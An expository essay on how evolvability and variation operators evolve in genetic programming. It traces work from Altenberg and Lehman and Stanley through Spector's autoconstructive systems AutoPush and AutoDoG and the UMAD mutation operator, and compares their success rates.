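A population can become more evolvable even while its operator stays the same, because an operator's effect depends on the programs it changes. *Emergent Phenomena in Genetic Programming* (Altenberg, 1994) roughly classifies adaptive systems and lists the representation in GP as partly specified by people and partly emergent. Programs that compute the same thing can be built from different pieces, and some of these pieces are better to recombine than others.

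In his work on evolvability in GP, Altenberg analyzed how such pieces could spread. Suppose that adding block X to a random program improves it 5% of the time, and adding block Y improves it 1% of the time. If crossover inserts each block 100 times, X produces about five improved programs and Y about one. The improved programs have more descendants, which carry more copies of X. Crossover then picks X more often and makes more improvements, although its procedure hasn't changed. Altenberg calls a block's chance of improving the programs it is added to its constructional fitness. This differs from the average fitness of the programs that already contain the block.

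This is also second-order selection, but it acts on pieces of code. It has an advantage over selecting operators because a useful block is favored in the same generation that it improves a program. But the same pressure applies on a plateau. Once adding a block rarely improves a program, the blocks that do the least damage should last longest, which fits Altenberg's prediction that programs shift from innovative to conservative code as a population matures.

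Lehman and Stanley (2013), in *Evolvability Is Inevitable*, go further and argue that evolvability can rise without any pressure to adapt. They define evolvability as the capacity to generate heritable variation in an organism's form or behavior, whether or not the variants are better. This is a weaker requirement than producing descendants better than oneself. An operator could meet it even if most of its children were much worse than their parents, as long as they varied in heritable ways.

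Their simplest model has 40,000 organisms on a grid of niches. An organism's evolvability is its probability of moving to a neighboring niche, which starts at 0.05 and occasionally changes by a small random amount. No organism is fitter than another. After 3,000 generations, the organisms far from the starting point are more evolvable than those near it, because organisms that move more often get further. The average evolvability of all the organisms has not changed, but it appears to have risen if one averages within each niche and then over all niches.

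In a second model, evolvability does rise. The population starts with one organism, every organism has two offspring, and each niche has room for five. Offspring that enter a full niche die. Lineages that often move between niches are more likely to reach empty ones and multiply there, so they make up a growing share of the population, even though chance alone decides which organisms survive within a niche. Lehman and Stanley found the same effect in simulated robots whose neural networks steered them through a maze. A robot's niche was the square where it stopped. When they assigned niches at random instead of by behavior, evolvability was significantly lower.

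This doesn't contradict the copier calculation, because variation and copying affect fitness differently here. Moving to a new niche never makes an organism less fit, so there is no equivalent of the ruined 30%. Copying becomes a disadvantage, because a copier's offspring soon fill their niche and have to compete for its five places. Lehman and Stanley also say they would expect no increase if all the niches were full from the start, which is again a condition about equilibrium. "Inevitable" is therefore too strong for most GP runs, where nothing limits the number of copies of a successful program and different behavior is usually worse.

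### Scoring an operator by its best child

A designer could set a minimum mutation rate, but one minimum may not suit the whole run, since a search needs large changes early on and very small ones when it fine-tunes a good solution. Banning clones sets a similar minimum.

Kumar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Mutation Rate Adaptation through Group Elite Selection*, changed the score instead. Their method keeps a small population of mutation rates beside the population of solutions. In each generation it works as follows:

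1. It selects parents from the best solutions and divides them into equal groups, one for each mutation rate.
2. It mutates every parent in a group at that group's rate.
3. It scores each rate by the single largest improvement in its group.
4. It keeps the best rate unchanged and replaces the others with slightly altered copies of the higher-scoring ones.

This score can pick up the rare successes that Edmonds' average missed. Suppose an operator ruins 30% of its children, leaves 65% unchanged and improves 5%. Its average result is well below a copier's. But a group of ten children has a 40% chance of including at least one improvement, and it almost certainly includes at least one unharmed child. The operator's best child therefore beats the copier's 40% of the time and almost always ties with it otherwise.

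Kumar and colleagues give a more general argument for solutions made of real numbers. If the mutation rate is very small, the landscape around a solution is nearly a straight slope. Gains and losses then cancel out on average, but the best of several children is still an improvement, and the improvement grows with the rate. If the rate is very large, mutation amounts to random search, and even the best child will tend to be worse than a parent that is already fairly good. The rate that gives the best expected top child must therefore be above zero. This is not guaranteed for the average child, and on the rugged functions they examined, the rate with the best average was zero.

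Kumar and colleagues compared the methods on six standard test functions with between 2 and 1,000 dimensions, using five random seeds. Ordinary self-adaptation did well only on relatively smooth functions, while group scoring beat the other practical methods on almost all the functions. The mutation rates it chose were also close to those of an impractical method that tries many rates 100 generations ahead and picks the best. To test the scoring rule separately from the rest of the method, they scored each group by its average instead of its best child and changed nothing else. The results were worse.

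The method lost to the one-fifth rule when both evolved neural networks to classify images. It also failed on MountainCar, a control task in which a controller gets almost no reward until it succeeds. The best child in a group provides no information if all the children score the same, and parity has some of this problem too. Performance also dropped sharply toward a single group, which allows only one fixed rate, and toward one solution per group, which leaves nothing to choose between. About ten groups of ten was reasonable for 100 solutions.

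One could also make second-order selection direct. *Modelling Evolvability in Genetic Programming* (Fowler, 2018) trained neural networks during a run to model the evolvability of programs, and used them in selection. Selection could then reward a program for its predicted evolvability before it had any descendants. The danger is that selection will favor programs whose evolvability the networks overestimate.

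Group scoring looks promising for evolved operators, but these experiments evolved only one number. Edmonds' 200 operators averaged three children each per generation. With three children, the operator in the example above would show an improvement only 14% of the time. Giving each operator ten children would have required a base population of 2,000 instead of 600 and more than three times as many program evaluations per generation.

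## How did later systems keep self-reproducing programs diverse?

Group scoring needs a separate population of operators, with several children from each. An autoconstructive system has no such population, so Spector and his colleagues turned after Pushpop to changing which programs could become parents and which children could enter the population.

The simplest way to prevent copying would be for the system to mutate every child from outside. SwarmEvolve 2.0 (2005), in which evolved programs controlled agents in a three-dimensional virtual world, did a version of this. According to Spector and colleagues, each program built its child, and the system then applied a mutation that the program could control. But outside mutation removes the pressure on programs to vary their own children. Spector and colleagues report that in Avida, which relies on outside mutation, nobody has seen a program's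 own method of variation contribute significantly to evolution. The later systems therefore had no outside mutation and relied on stricter rules about birth.

### Rules about a lineage's past

Spector designed AutoPush (2010) to solve problems better than Pushpop and to be easier to analyze. It used the third version of Push. Programs built children only on demand, not during fitness testing. Reproduction was asexual, so each program had a single line of ancestors, and the system could record that lineage and use it to decide which programs reproduced.

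AutoPush favored parents that could reproduce, performed well and came from a lineage that was not stagnant. A lineage counted as stagnant if it had passed a certain length and its performance had not changed during its most recent half. At birth, the system rejected any child that was identical to an ancestor or a potential sibling, or that had an illegal size. It also rejected children from parents with a fitness penalty, such as one for never terminating, and from lineages that had improved too little or had changed by the same amount every time.

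Spector defined two measures for these last rules. Improvement is an average over the lineage's history, weighted toward recent generations. Each generation counts as 1 if performance rose, −1 if it fell and 0 if it stayed the same. If the weights halve with each step into the past, a lineage that improved twice and then stayed the same twice scores 0.2. With the order reversed, it scores 0.8. Discrepancy measures how much two programs differ, by counting how often every distinct expression occurs in each and adding up the differences.

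These rules catch the lineage that could evade Pushpop's clone ban by adding one useless `INTEGER.+` to each child. Every child contains one more addition and one more nested program than its parent. AutoPush would stop the lineage because this makes the discrepancy 2 in every generation. The lineage would also count as stagnant because its performance never changes.

A slightly less regular lineage could still pass the discrepancy rule, for example by adding sometimes one useless instruction and sometimes two. The stagnation rule is harder to get around, but it requires only a change in performance, so a decline satisfies it. The improvement rule doesn't accept a decline, but on a problem such as parity it could end a lineage that is still several changes away from its first gain.

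### One lineage from founder to solution

Spector reported solutions to y = x³ − 2x² − x, y = x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x³ − 2, and some prime-generating polynomials, which are formulas that give primes at successive whole numbers. This was progress, since Pushpop had solved problems such as y = 5x² + x − 2, but Spector called the results preliminary. He wrote in the accompanying chapter that no system with evolving operators or parameters had yet shown more practical power than standard systems.

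The gain in analysis was clearer, because Spector could trace the lineage that solved the first of these formulas and read its reproductive code at several points. The founder consisted of the number 2 and nine instructions, including `code_rand`, which creates random code, and `code_append`, which joins pieces of code. Its children were copies of it with one random instruction added at the front. Six generations later, a descendant made of two sub-expressions put a random instruction in front of each, so every child received two new instructions instead of one. One of those children solved the problem.

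The founder has no `in` instruction, so it couldn't read x. The solution still contains the founder's code, intact at the innermost level, but the instructions that accumulated around it include an `in`. These came from a simple operator that kept adding random instructions to the outside of the program.

The method of reproduction changed during this run, and Pushpop had never produced an example this easy to read. However, the change was not clearly an improvement. AutoPush forbade a lineage from having the same discrepancy in every generation, as one that kept adding exactly one instruction would have, so this rule may have favored any departure from the founder's method. Adding two instructions per child might also have been no better than adding one. Spector traced this lineage because it had succeeded, and others may have made the same change and failed. Still, he ended his talk with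 a "bold (unsupported!) prediction" that the most powerful practical GP systems of the future would be autoconstructive.

### Order and Majority

Kyle Harrington, then at Brandeis University, began working on autoconstruction with Spector and the computer scientist Jordan Pollack. With Tosch, they published the paper *Compositional Autoconstructive Dynamics* in 2011. The following year, *Autoconstructive evolution for structural problems*, by Harrington, Spector and colleagues, compared autoconstruction with PushGP on two artificial problems of adjustable size.

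In these problems, called Order and Majority, a program's score depends only on which symbols it contains and how they are arranged, not on what it computes. For each number i there is a symbol Xᵢ and an opposite, X̄ᵢ. In Order, a program gets a point for i if Xᵢ appears before X̄ᵢ. In Majority, it gets the point if it contains Xᵢ at least once and at least as often as X̄ᵢ. A program with the symbols X₁, X̄₁, X̄₁, X₂, in that sequence, scores 2 on Order but only 1 on Majority, because X̄₁ outnumbers X₁.

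These problems suit a study of operators because the effect of any change is easy to calculate. In Order, once X₁ comes first, code added later in the program can't lose the point, so an operator that only appends code is safe. The same operator can lower the score in Majority. Increasing the number of symbols also shows how much more effort each method needs as the problem grows, which is more informative than success on one formula.

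The programs built their children with zippers. A zipper stores a tree together with a selected place in it, so that a program can move the selection up, down or sideways and edit the tree there. Edmonds' operators worked on a very similar structure. Harrington and Pollack had already used zippers for meta-genetic programming in a 2011 technical report.

Spector and colleagues summarize the rule for children in this system as "no cloning + neutral-or-better error", meaning that a child had to differ from its parent and be no worse at the problem. This directly addresses the copier calculation, because damaged children can't take up places in the population, though a program that varies its children still wastes more of its attempts than one that barely changes them. The rule also prevents any temporary loss in performance. A lineage could therefore cross a valley between a program and a better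 one, such as those in Clune and colleagues' experiments, only in a single jump. Order and Majority have no wide valleys, because each missing symbol can earn its point separately, so success on them would show little about how the rule works on harder problems.

### Genomes that translate into programs

AutoDoG (Autoconstructive Diversification of Genomes) followed in 2016. Its programs build genomes, which the system translates into Push programs before running them.

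The genome format is called Plush, where the "l" stands for "linear". A Plush genome is a flat row of genes that is translated into a Push program, which contains nested lists in parentheses. Each gene holds an instruction and two markers. One marker gives the number of code blocks that end after the instruction, and the other can silence the instruction, so the translation leaves it out. Spector and colleagues call these markers epigenetic, by analogy with chemical marks that affect whether a biological gene is active.

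`exec_if` always opens two blocks in translation. It takes a Boolean value and runs the first block if the value is true and the second if it is false.

| Instruction | `exec_if` | `integer_add` | `integer_sub` | `integer_mult` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks closed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Silenced | No | No | No | No |

This genome becomes `exec_if ( integer_add ) ( integer_sub ) integer_mult`. The program adds or subtracts, depending on the Boolean, and then multiplies in either case. If the marker on `integer_add` changes from 1 to 0, the first block continues to the next marker and the program becomes `exec_if ( integer_add integer_sub ) ( integer_mult )`. It now multiplies only if the Boolean is false. Silencing the last gene instead would remove the multiplication from the program but keep it in the genome, where a later change could restore it.

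The flat format makes it easier to write a useful operator. A program can copy a stretch of genes from one genome to another without finding matching parentheses. It can also change any gene in the row as easily as the first, whereas in nested code it may have to search through inner lists to reach one. The markers also make instructions such as `exec_if` more likely to receive blocks of code to work on. *Comparison of Linear Genome Representations For Software Synthesis* (2019) later recommended another linear format, Plushy, for future work with PushGP.

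AutoDoG has 25 instructions for handling genomes. Most of them copy, delete, silence or move things. Only `gene_randomize`, which replaces a gene with a random one, can introduce an instruction that neither parent has. A lineage that lost it would be limited to the genes already in the population and those introduced by random newcomers. The same risk arose in Edmonds' operator population when `up1` and `up2` became rare.

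### A separate run for reproduction

Like AutoPush, AutoDoG keeps reproduction separate from fitness testing. After testing, the system selects two parents and runs the first one again, this time only to make a child. Both parents' genomes start on a genome stack, and the genome on top when the run ends is the child.

During this run, instructions that read the problem's input do nothing, so the child can't depend on that input. Certain instructions also return random numbers and Boolean values, whereas during fitness testing they always return 0 and false. This lets a program behave predictably when it solves the problem and still have a different child each time it reproduces.

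The second parent is available but not compulsory. The first parent may take half of its genes, one gene or none.

### Selecting parents one case at a time

AutoDoG selects parents by lexicase selection, which compares programs on one fitness case at a time instead of adding up each program's errors. For each parent, the system shuffles the fitness cases and starts with the whole population. It keeps only the programs with the lowest error on the first case, then the best of these on the second case, and so on. If several programs remain at the end, it chooses one at random.

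Suppose there are three programs and three fitness cases, with these errors.

| Program | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| L | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| M | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If case 1 comes first, K and L remain because both have an error of 0, and M is eliminated. K then wins if case 2 is next, and L wins if case 3 is next. If case 2 comes first, K wins immediately, and if case 3 comes first, L does. Over the six possible orders, K and L each win three times and M never wins.

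Tournament selection on total error would give the opposite result, because M would win every tournament it entered. But M is mediocre on every case, while K and L have each solved two of the three. A child with K's method for case 2 and L's method for case 3 might solve the whole problem. Spector and colleagues say that lexicase selection seems to help with problems they call uncompromising, where a program has to do as well as possible on every case and can't make up for a failure on one case by doing well on others.

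It also protects diversity, because having many copies gives a program no advantage over a specialist. If 598 of 600 programs were copies of K, with one L and one M, the single L would still be selected half the time. With tournaments of seven programs, L would take part in only about one in 86 tournaments.

However, this protection disappears if one program matches or beats every other program on each case and beats them all on at least one, because lexicase selection then chooses it every time. If that program copied itself, its copies would fill the entire next generation, whereas copies under tournament selection needed four generations to reach 98% in the earlier calculation. Lexicase selection therefore makes a rule against clones more important in this situation.

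### The diversification test

Pushpop compared a child with its parent. AutoDoG instead examines how the child itself would reproduce:

1. The system runs the new program several times, with itself as its mate, to produce temporary children.
2. It compares the temporary children with the program and with each other. They all have to be different.
3. It measures how far each one is from the program. At least some of these distances have to differ.
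4. It discards the temporary children. If the program passed, it enters the population.
5. If the program failed, the system generates a random program and tests that instead.
6. If the random program also fails, an individual with an empty genome takes the place.

The distance is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into another. The system calculates it on the translated programs, not the genomes, so changing a gene that stays silent doesn't add to the distance. In the 2016 version, Spector and colleagues used two temporary children.

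Step 3 excludes operators that always change the same amount. For example, a program that replaces one randomly chosen instruction in each child fails because both children are at a distance of 1 from the parent, even though they nearly always differ from each other. If it replaced one or two instructions with equal probability, the two distances would differ half the time, and it would pass in those cases. If it replaced one to ten instructions, it would pass about nine times out of ten.

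AutoDoG can replace a child that fails the test with a random program at any point in the run, whereas Pushpop stopped adding random programs once its population was reproductively competent. If an AutoDoG population lost its ability to vary, more children would fail the test and more random programs would enter. This makes complete collapse much less likely, but it also means that some variation comes from outside the programs' own reproductive code.

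### What the test lets through

When a system bans clones, the advantage that exact copiers had passes to the programs that change their offspring as little as the rules allow.

Suppose one lineage changes between one and ten instructions in long programs and ruins 3% of its children, while a bolder lineage ruins 30%. If they are equally fit and pass the test equally often, the bolder lineage shrinks relative to the cautious one by a factor of 0.7/0.97, or about 0.72, per generation. After ten generations, its relative size is down to 4% of what it was. Against an exact copier it would be down to 3%, so banning exact copies barely changes the competition.

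A lineage can do even better by changing only code that has no effect, which Pushpop's ban also allowed. If each program added one to ten instructions that the interpreter always skips, it would usually pass the test. Such a lineage could start with 100 genes and continue for more than 120 generations before reaching a limit of 800 genes.

AutoDoG sets no upper limit on change either. A program whose reproductive code discarded both parents' genes and returned a random genome of random length would almost always pass. Spector and colleagues list the hazards of autoconstruction as including clones, dead-enders and "error catastrophes", in which children inherit too little that is useful for selection to build on. AutoDoG relies on selection to remove programs that randomize their children, and this can happen only after those children have done badly.

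A more basic gap is that the test does not require the variation operators themselves to change. Spector and colleagues distinguish diversity, in which individuals vary, from diversification, in which individuals produce descendants that differ in various ways. For evolution itself to evolve, they also want recursive variance, in which descendants differ in how they vary their own offspring. The test enforces only diversification. A program could pass it generation after generation by randomizing any number of its other genes while never changing those that control reproduction. Its variation operator would then stay fixed, as in ordinary GP.

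Spector and colleagues acknowledged this and were considering tests on more generations of temporary descendants. These would take more computation and would still measure only whether reproduction varies, not whether it produces useful descendants. In *Work in Progress on Autoconstructive Evolution*, slides for an October 2016 conference, Spector said the open question was how to tell whether an individual can produce diverse and adaptive descendants.

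### Replace Space With Newline

Spector and colleagues tested AutoDoG on a problem called Replace Space With Newline, from a set of 29 programming exercises drawn from introductory textbooks. A program receives a string. It has to print the string with every space replaced by a line break, and also return the number of characters that are not spaces or other whitespace. Here is a solution from their slides, after simplification:

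`(\space char_dup exec_dup in1 \newline string_replacechar print_string string_removechar string_length)`

When the program runs on the input "a b", its first two instructions put two spaces on the character stack. `exec_dup` makes the next instruction run twice, so there are two copies of the input on the string stack. The program then adds a line break, replaces the space in one copy with it, and prints the result. This replacement uses one of the two spaces on the character stack, and the program uses the other to remove the space from the second copy. The remaining string, "ab", has length 2.

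The paper describes the problem as requiring conditionals and either iteration or recursion. This solution has no conditional and no loop over the characters, because `string_replacechar` and `string_removechar` work on whole strings. These instructions make the problem somewhat easier than that description suggests. It is still far harder than the formulas that Pushpop and AutoPush solved, because a program has to handle several data types and produce two outputs. Spector and colleagues had never seen a random program solve it.

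AutoDoG solved the problem in about 5 to 10% of runs. The best earlier success rate reported in the paper is about 50%, with hand-written operators, while Spector and colleagues report up to about 95% for PushGP in their slides. At AutoDoG's rate, ten runs have a 40 to 65% chance of producing at least one solution, compared with 99.9% at a success rate of 50%.

Browning (2017) still counts this as a success in a student paper on the system, *Automating Algorithm Design through Autoconstruction*, because AutoDoG has to learn how to construct offspring as well as how to solve the problem. That is a fair reason not to expect equal success rates. But a user who wants the problem solved gains nothing from the extra automation unless it eventually saves work or finds solutions that ordinary GP can't. People also had to design AutoDoG's genome instructions and its diversification test. The result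 does show that programs can build their own offspring and still occasionally solve a problem of this difficulty, which no earlier autoconstructive system had done.

### Two runs compared

To see whether methods of reproduction changed during a run, Spector and colleagues compared one successful AutoDoG run with one successful run of ordinary PushGP. For each birth, they measured the edit distance between the parent's genome and the child's. They counted each gene's instruction and two markers as separate items, so a genome of 100 genes had 300 items.

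| | PushGP | AutoDoG |
|---|---|---|
| Parent-child distances | Consistently under about 200 | Up to nearly 2,500 |
| Pattern of distances | Stable after the first generations | Distinct clusters that appear and disappear |
| Genome sizes | Narrow range, with slight growth | From nearly 0 to the limit of 800 genes |

The largest distances occurred around generation 100. They were close to the maximum possible, since 800 genes have 2,400 items, so these children had almost nothing in common with the parents they were compared with. Most changes were much smaller. A quarter of the distances were below 5 and half were below 20, which for a genome of 100 genes is a change of less than 7%. We would expect small steps if the pressure toward copying still operated under the ban. But small steps may also be useful, and we can't tell from the distances alone which explanation is right.

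The clusters presumably correspond to different ways of reproducing. In one, genomes shrank from about 100 genes around generation 25 to almost none by generation 75, and then the cluster disappeared. Spector and colleagues suggest that its programs became too short to perform well or to pass the diversification test. In another, which began around generation 80, genomes grew in steps until they reached the size limit, where the largest stayed for about 50 generations. Each cluster seems to have had an operator with a consistent bias toward shorter or longer genomes, which descendants inherited until the cluster died out or reached the limit.

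The successful lineage began with a random program added in generation 91 because another program's child had failed the diversification test. Its descendants had genomes of just under 100 genes until around generation 140, when the lineage split. One branch stayed at about that size, while genomes in the branch that produced the solution grew slowly toward 200 genes.

Lexicase selection probably helped a random program compete after 90 generations of evolution, because the newcomer only had to be among the best on whichever test cases came first. Its descendants could then have taken useful genes from their mates. Under tournament selection on total error, a random program would have had a much poorer chance of becoming a parent at that stage.

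### Better operators or just different ones?

The comparison shows that how much children differed from their parents varied widely during the AutoDoG run, and that distinct ways of changing size persisted in particular lineages. This is hard to explain unless programs inherited different reproductive code. Spector and colleagues conclude that variation methods evolved during the run, but they call the data anecdotal.

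It is unclear whether the reproductive methods improved. If 90 generations of selection had produced steadily better operators, we would expect the winner to descend from them, but its founder's reproductive code was newly generated at random. Earlier generations may still have contributed genes through the winning lineage's mates, but those genes could have been for solving the problem, not for reproducing. The best evidence for improvement is the later split, in which the branch whose genomes grew succeeded. Spector and colleagues infer that small increases in size sometimes came with small gains in performance. But size can also grow without helping, and a single branch in a single run could have won by chance.

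This was a successful run, which makes the role of its changing operators harder to judge. If AutoDoG succeeds in 5 to 10% of runs, most runs fail, and the failed runs may have had the same clusters, climbs in genome size and late newcomers. If they did, changing operators would be a normal feature of AutoDoG and wouldn't explain why this run succeeded.

A more direct test would apply reproductive code from early and late in a run to the same parents. If the code has improved, the late versions should produce improved children more often. The parents would have to come from several stages of the run, because reproductive code may work well only on programs like those it evolved with.

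One could also stop using inherited reproductive code. At each birth, the system would generate a random program that passes the diversification test and run it on the two selected genomes, in place of the first parent's code. Selection, the genome format and the supply of newcomers would stay the same. If this system solved the problem as often as AutoDoG, passing on reproductive code would have contributed nothing to AutoDoG's success.

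Spector and colleagues didn't know which of AutoDoG's new features accounted for its better results, but lexicase selection is an obvious candidate, since it had already allowed ordinary PushGP to solve more of the same exercises in fewer generations. Removing one feature at a time would help identify the cause, but this requires many runs when success rates are low. An 80% chance of detecting a drop from 10% to 5% would require more than 400 runs of each version.

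The designers also had to decide how much of an operator to write themselves. By October 2016, Spector was adding high-level instructions that perform a whole mutation or a form of crossover, with settings that the program supplies. Browning describes one, `genome_uniform_addition`, which inserts random genes throughout a genome at a rate taken from the floating-point stack. Some of the designers thought such instructions gave the system too much help, but without them solutions might take much longer to appear or never appear. The instructions make a random program far more likely to reproduce in a sensible way. But if programs relied mostly on one of these instructions, evolution would mainly adjust its rate, which is close to ordinary self-adaptation.

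## Have self-built offspring matched hand-written operators?

In July 2017, a year after the first AutoDoG results, Spector and Moscovici reported that autoconstructive evolution could now succeed as often and as quickly as ordinary GP, and that it had solved a problem ordinary GP never had. The first AutoDoG had solved Replace Space With Newline in at most a tenth of its runs, and the new version solved it in three quarters of its runs. But the new version also gave its programs much more help, which may explain some of the improvement.

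### What changed in AutoDoG

Spector began adding high-level genome instructions in 2016, and by 2017 AutoDoG had 30 for building children. Twelve only manage the stack of genomes, for example by duplicating or swapping genomes. Thirteen make uniform changes, so every gene has the same chance of changing. One deletes genes, another mixes two genomes, and others alter only the whole numbers in a genome or only its silencing markers.

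With this set, `( genome_parent1 0.09 genome_uniform_addition )` is a complete operator. It copies the first parent's genome and inserts random genes throughout it at a rate of 0.09. Programs in the 2016 version had to build something similar from instructions that mostly handled one gene at a time.

The system also began to delete random genes from every child genome after the parent program built it. Spector and Moscovici called this entropy. By default, the system deletes each gene with a probability of 0.1. An exact copy of a 100-gene genome loses ten genes on average and has about one chance in 38,000 of surviving intact. A lineage that only copied itself would have about 35 genes left after ten generations and 12 after twenty.

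Entropy is a more thorough remedy for self-copying programs than a ban on clones, because it also shrinks lineages that barely change their children, unless they add genes. Unlike the outside mutation that Spector and colleagues had avoided, entropy only removes genes, so every new gene still has to come from a program's own instructions.

But entropy can also remove genes that a program needs. If it needs 20 particular genes, a child that inherits all 20 keeps the full set only 12% of the time. Programs therefore can't depend on many genes unless they carry spare copies.

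The last change was age-mediated parent selection, which favors young lineages. To choose each parent, the system picks an age limit at random from the ages in the population and considers only programs younger than that limit. A program older than 90% of the population is eligible about 10% of the time, while the youngest are almost always eligible.

A child's age is the age of the program that built it plus the child's similarity, from 0 to 1, to the parent it resembles more. Over 50 generations, a lineage of near-copies ages by almost 50, while a lineage with a similarity of 0.5 at each step ages by 25. The rule therefore gives lineages that change quickly more time to become good, whereas selection normally gives them less.

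### Twenty runs

With all three changes, AutoDoG solved Replace Space With Newline in 15 of 20 runs within 300 generations, and in all 20 by generation 628. Spector and Moscovici also report 80% success on Mirror Image, in which a program must decide whether one list of numbers is the reverse of another.

AutoDoG's 15 successes in 20 runs give a 95% interval of about 53% to 89% for its true success rate. Whether that rivals ordinary GP depends on which version of GP it is compared with. In *Program Synthesis using Uniform Mutation by Addition and Deletion*, Helmuth, McPhee and Spector (2018) recorded 58 successes in 100 PushGP runs on Replace Space With Newline with the standard operators of the time, and 87 in 100 on Mirror Image. AutoDoG was about level with those operators, but PushGP's best reported rate on Replace Space With Newline, about 95%, is above the interval.

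All 20 runs eventually succeeded, so none got stuck permanently. This is also encouraging, because Edmonds' operators tended to end up as copiers, and more time would probably not have helped. Twenty successes in 20 runs would be unlikely if the eventual success rate were much below 84%.

Counting generations seems fair here, provided the populations were the same size. AutoDoG runs programs a few extra times to build and test children, but this adds little work because it already runs each program on many fitness cases.

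The choice of problems limits the claim more. *Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sobania, Schweim and Rothlauf, 2021) surveyed 54 studies that used the same 29 problems. Thirty of them solved Replace Space With Newline, more than solved any other problem, and 22 solved Mirror Image. A system could match ordinary GP on both and still fall behind on harder problems.

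### String Differences

The other milestone involves a harder problem, String Differences. A program receives two strings and, for every position where they differ, prints a line with the position and both characters. It stops at the end of the shorter string. The optimization software HeuristicLab includes this problem and gives the example of "dealer" and "dollars", for which the correct lines are `1 e o`, `2 a l` and `4 e a`, counting positions from 0. The program has to move through both strings in step, track its position, and print only when the characters differ.

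Spector and Moscovici wrote that ordinary GP had not solved this "despite many efforts/configurations", while autoconstruction had solved it three times with the new instructions and entropy. They did not report the number of runs for either method, so the success rates are unknown. Three solutions in 20 runs would be much more impressive than three in 300. Even with 100 runs of each method, three successes to none would be weak evidence that autoconstruction was better. If the methods were equally good, all three successes would come from autoconstruction about 12% of the time.

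The first of the three solutions is general, working for strings of any length that the step limit allows. It tracks its position by the depth of the Boolean stack, which a programmer would be unlikely to do. Presumably each comparison leaves one Boolean on the stack, so the depth equals the number of positions already compared.

This program made its children by uniform addition at a rate of about 0.0921, and entropy then deleted genes at a rate of 0.1. With an addition rate a and a deletion rate d, the expected length of a child is (1 + a)(1 − d) times that of its parent. An addition rate of about 0.111 would balance a deletion rate of 0.1. At 0.0921, children are on average 1.7% shorter than their parents, and a lineage would halve in length in about 40 generations if selection didn't favor longer children.

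This is a sensible operator, and its rate was not set by hand. However, entropy allows only a fairly narrow range of rates, because lineages with much lower rates shrink to nothing and those with much higher rates run into the size limit. The evolved rate may therefore be an adaptation to entropy and have little to do with String Differences. One could test this by changing the entropy rate. If the best lineages always ended up near the new balance point, whatever the problem, evolution would only be compensating for the damage entropy does.

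### From the evolved operator to UMAD

Together, the program's additions and the system's deletions form a mutation operator that inserts random genes throughout a genome and then removes genes at random. People soon built this operator into ordinary GP. In *Genetic Programming with Autoconstructive Evolution*, a later version of the same slides, Spector (2017) added that ordinary GP had now solved String Differences once, using an add/delete method "discovered by" autoconstruction.

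In 2018, Helmuth and colleagues published such an operator as uniform mutation by addition and deletion (UMAD). It makes two passes over a single parent's genome:

1. For each gene, it inserts a random new gene with probability a, either just before the existing gene or just after it.
2. It goes through the lengthened genome and deletes each gene with probability d.

The genome keeps its length on average if the deletion rate is a/(1 + a), where a is the addition rate. Helmuth and colleagues used an addition rate of 0.09, which gives a deletion rate of 0.0826. They also tested a version that shrinks genomes slightly, with an addition rate of 0.09 and a deletion rate of 0.1. The first String Differences solution had almost exactly these rates.

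The history of UMAD is more complicated than evolution inventing an operator and people copying it. Helmuth and colleagues describe their rates as mostly arbitrary, and they justify UMAD with an argument about search paths, without reference to the 2017 runs. The instructions that Spector and Moscovici listed in July 2017 already included `genome_uniform_addition_and_deletion`, so somebody had already thought of combining addition and deletion and written the instruction. The successful program used a different ready-made instruction, supplied a number, and left the deletion to the system.

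Spector's remark suggests that the autoconstructive runs drew his attention to this combination, which is a contribution, though a smaller one than inventing it.

The argument about paths starts from a parent ABC and a desired child ADC. An operator that only replaces genes can produce ADC directly or in two steps, through AAC or ACC. If both of those programs are too poor to survive, only the direct path remains. UMAD can also go through AC, ABDC or ADBC. In *Evolving Code*, Spector (2019) counts 15 two-step paths for UMAD in this example and two for replacement. In an example with five genes, he counts 974 three-step paths for UMAD and 14 for replacement.

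These counts alone are weak evidence, because the paths are not equally likely and UMAD also has more ways to go wrong. The experiments are better evidence. Helmuth and colleagues ran each operator 100 times on each of 25 exercises. The table gives the percentages of successful runs, with averages calculated from their results and the AutoDoG figures added for comparison.

| Method | Replace Space With Newline | Mirror Image | Average over 25 exercises |
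|---|---|---|---|
| PushGP, standard operators | 58 | 87 | 27 |
| PushGP, replacement at a rate of 0.09 | 92 | 100 | 35 |
| PushGP, UMAD | 87 | 100 | 40 |
| PushGP, shrinking UMAD | 87 | 100 | 40 |
| AutoDoG, 2017 | 75 | 80 | |

UMAD did significantly better than the standard operators on nine exercises and the shrinking version on eleven. Neither did significantly worse on any.

Nearly two thirds of the improvement in the average came just from raising the standard mutation operator's replacement rate from one gene in a hundred to nine, with no separate additions or deletions. So the hand-written operators that AutoDoG rivaled in 2017 had a mutation rate that was much too low, while entropy forced AutoDoG's programs to make large changes.

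UMAD also needed no recombination. When Helmuth and colleagues made half the children with a crossover called alternation, which copies genes first from one parent and then from the other, success on Replace Space With Newline fell from 87 to 62. Autoconstructive programs can vary in whether and how they use a mate's genes, but that may help little on exercises like these.

### How good was the match?

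On Replace Space With Newline, AutoDoG's success rate was 75% and UMAD's was 87%, but with only 20 AutoDoG runs, the difference could easily be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap on Mirror Image. If AutoDoG's 80% there also comes from 20 runs, it failed four times, while UMAD never failed in 100 runs. If both methods were equally likely to succeed, all four failures would occur in AutoDoG's runs less than once in 1,000 times.

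The comparison may even overstate AutoDoG's success. Helmuth and colleagues counted a run as successful only if its program also gave correct answers on test cases not used during the run. Spector and Moscovici do not say whether they required this.

The shrinking version of UMAD is close to a proper control for the effect of inheriting the operator. It has nearly the same rates as an operator that evolved in AutoDoG, but it is fixed from the first generation, and programs don't have to carry or protect any code for reproduction. It did at least as well as AutoDoG on both exercises. These results give a user no reason to prefer the autoconstructive version, but they don't prove that inheriting the operator was useless, because the two systems differed in other ways and the operators in the Replace Space With Newline runs may have differed from the one that shrinking UMAD resembles.

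People also supplied most of what made the 2017 version work. They wrote the uniform instructions, so little more than a rate was left to evolve. They also imposed the deletion, and no lineage could evolve to delete less.

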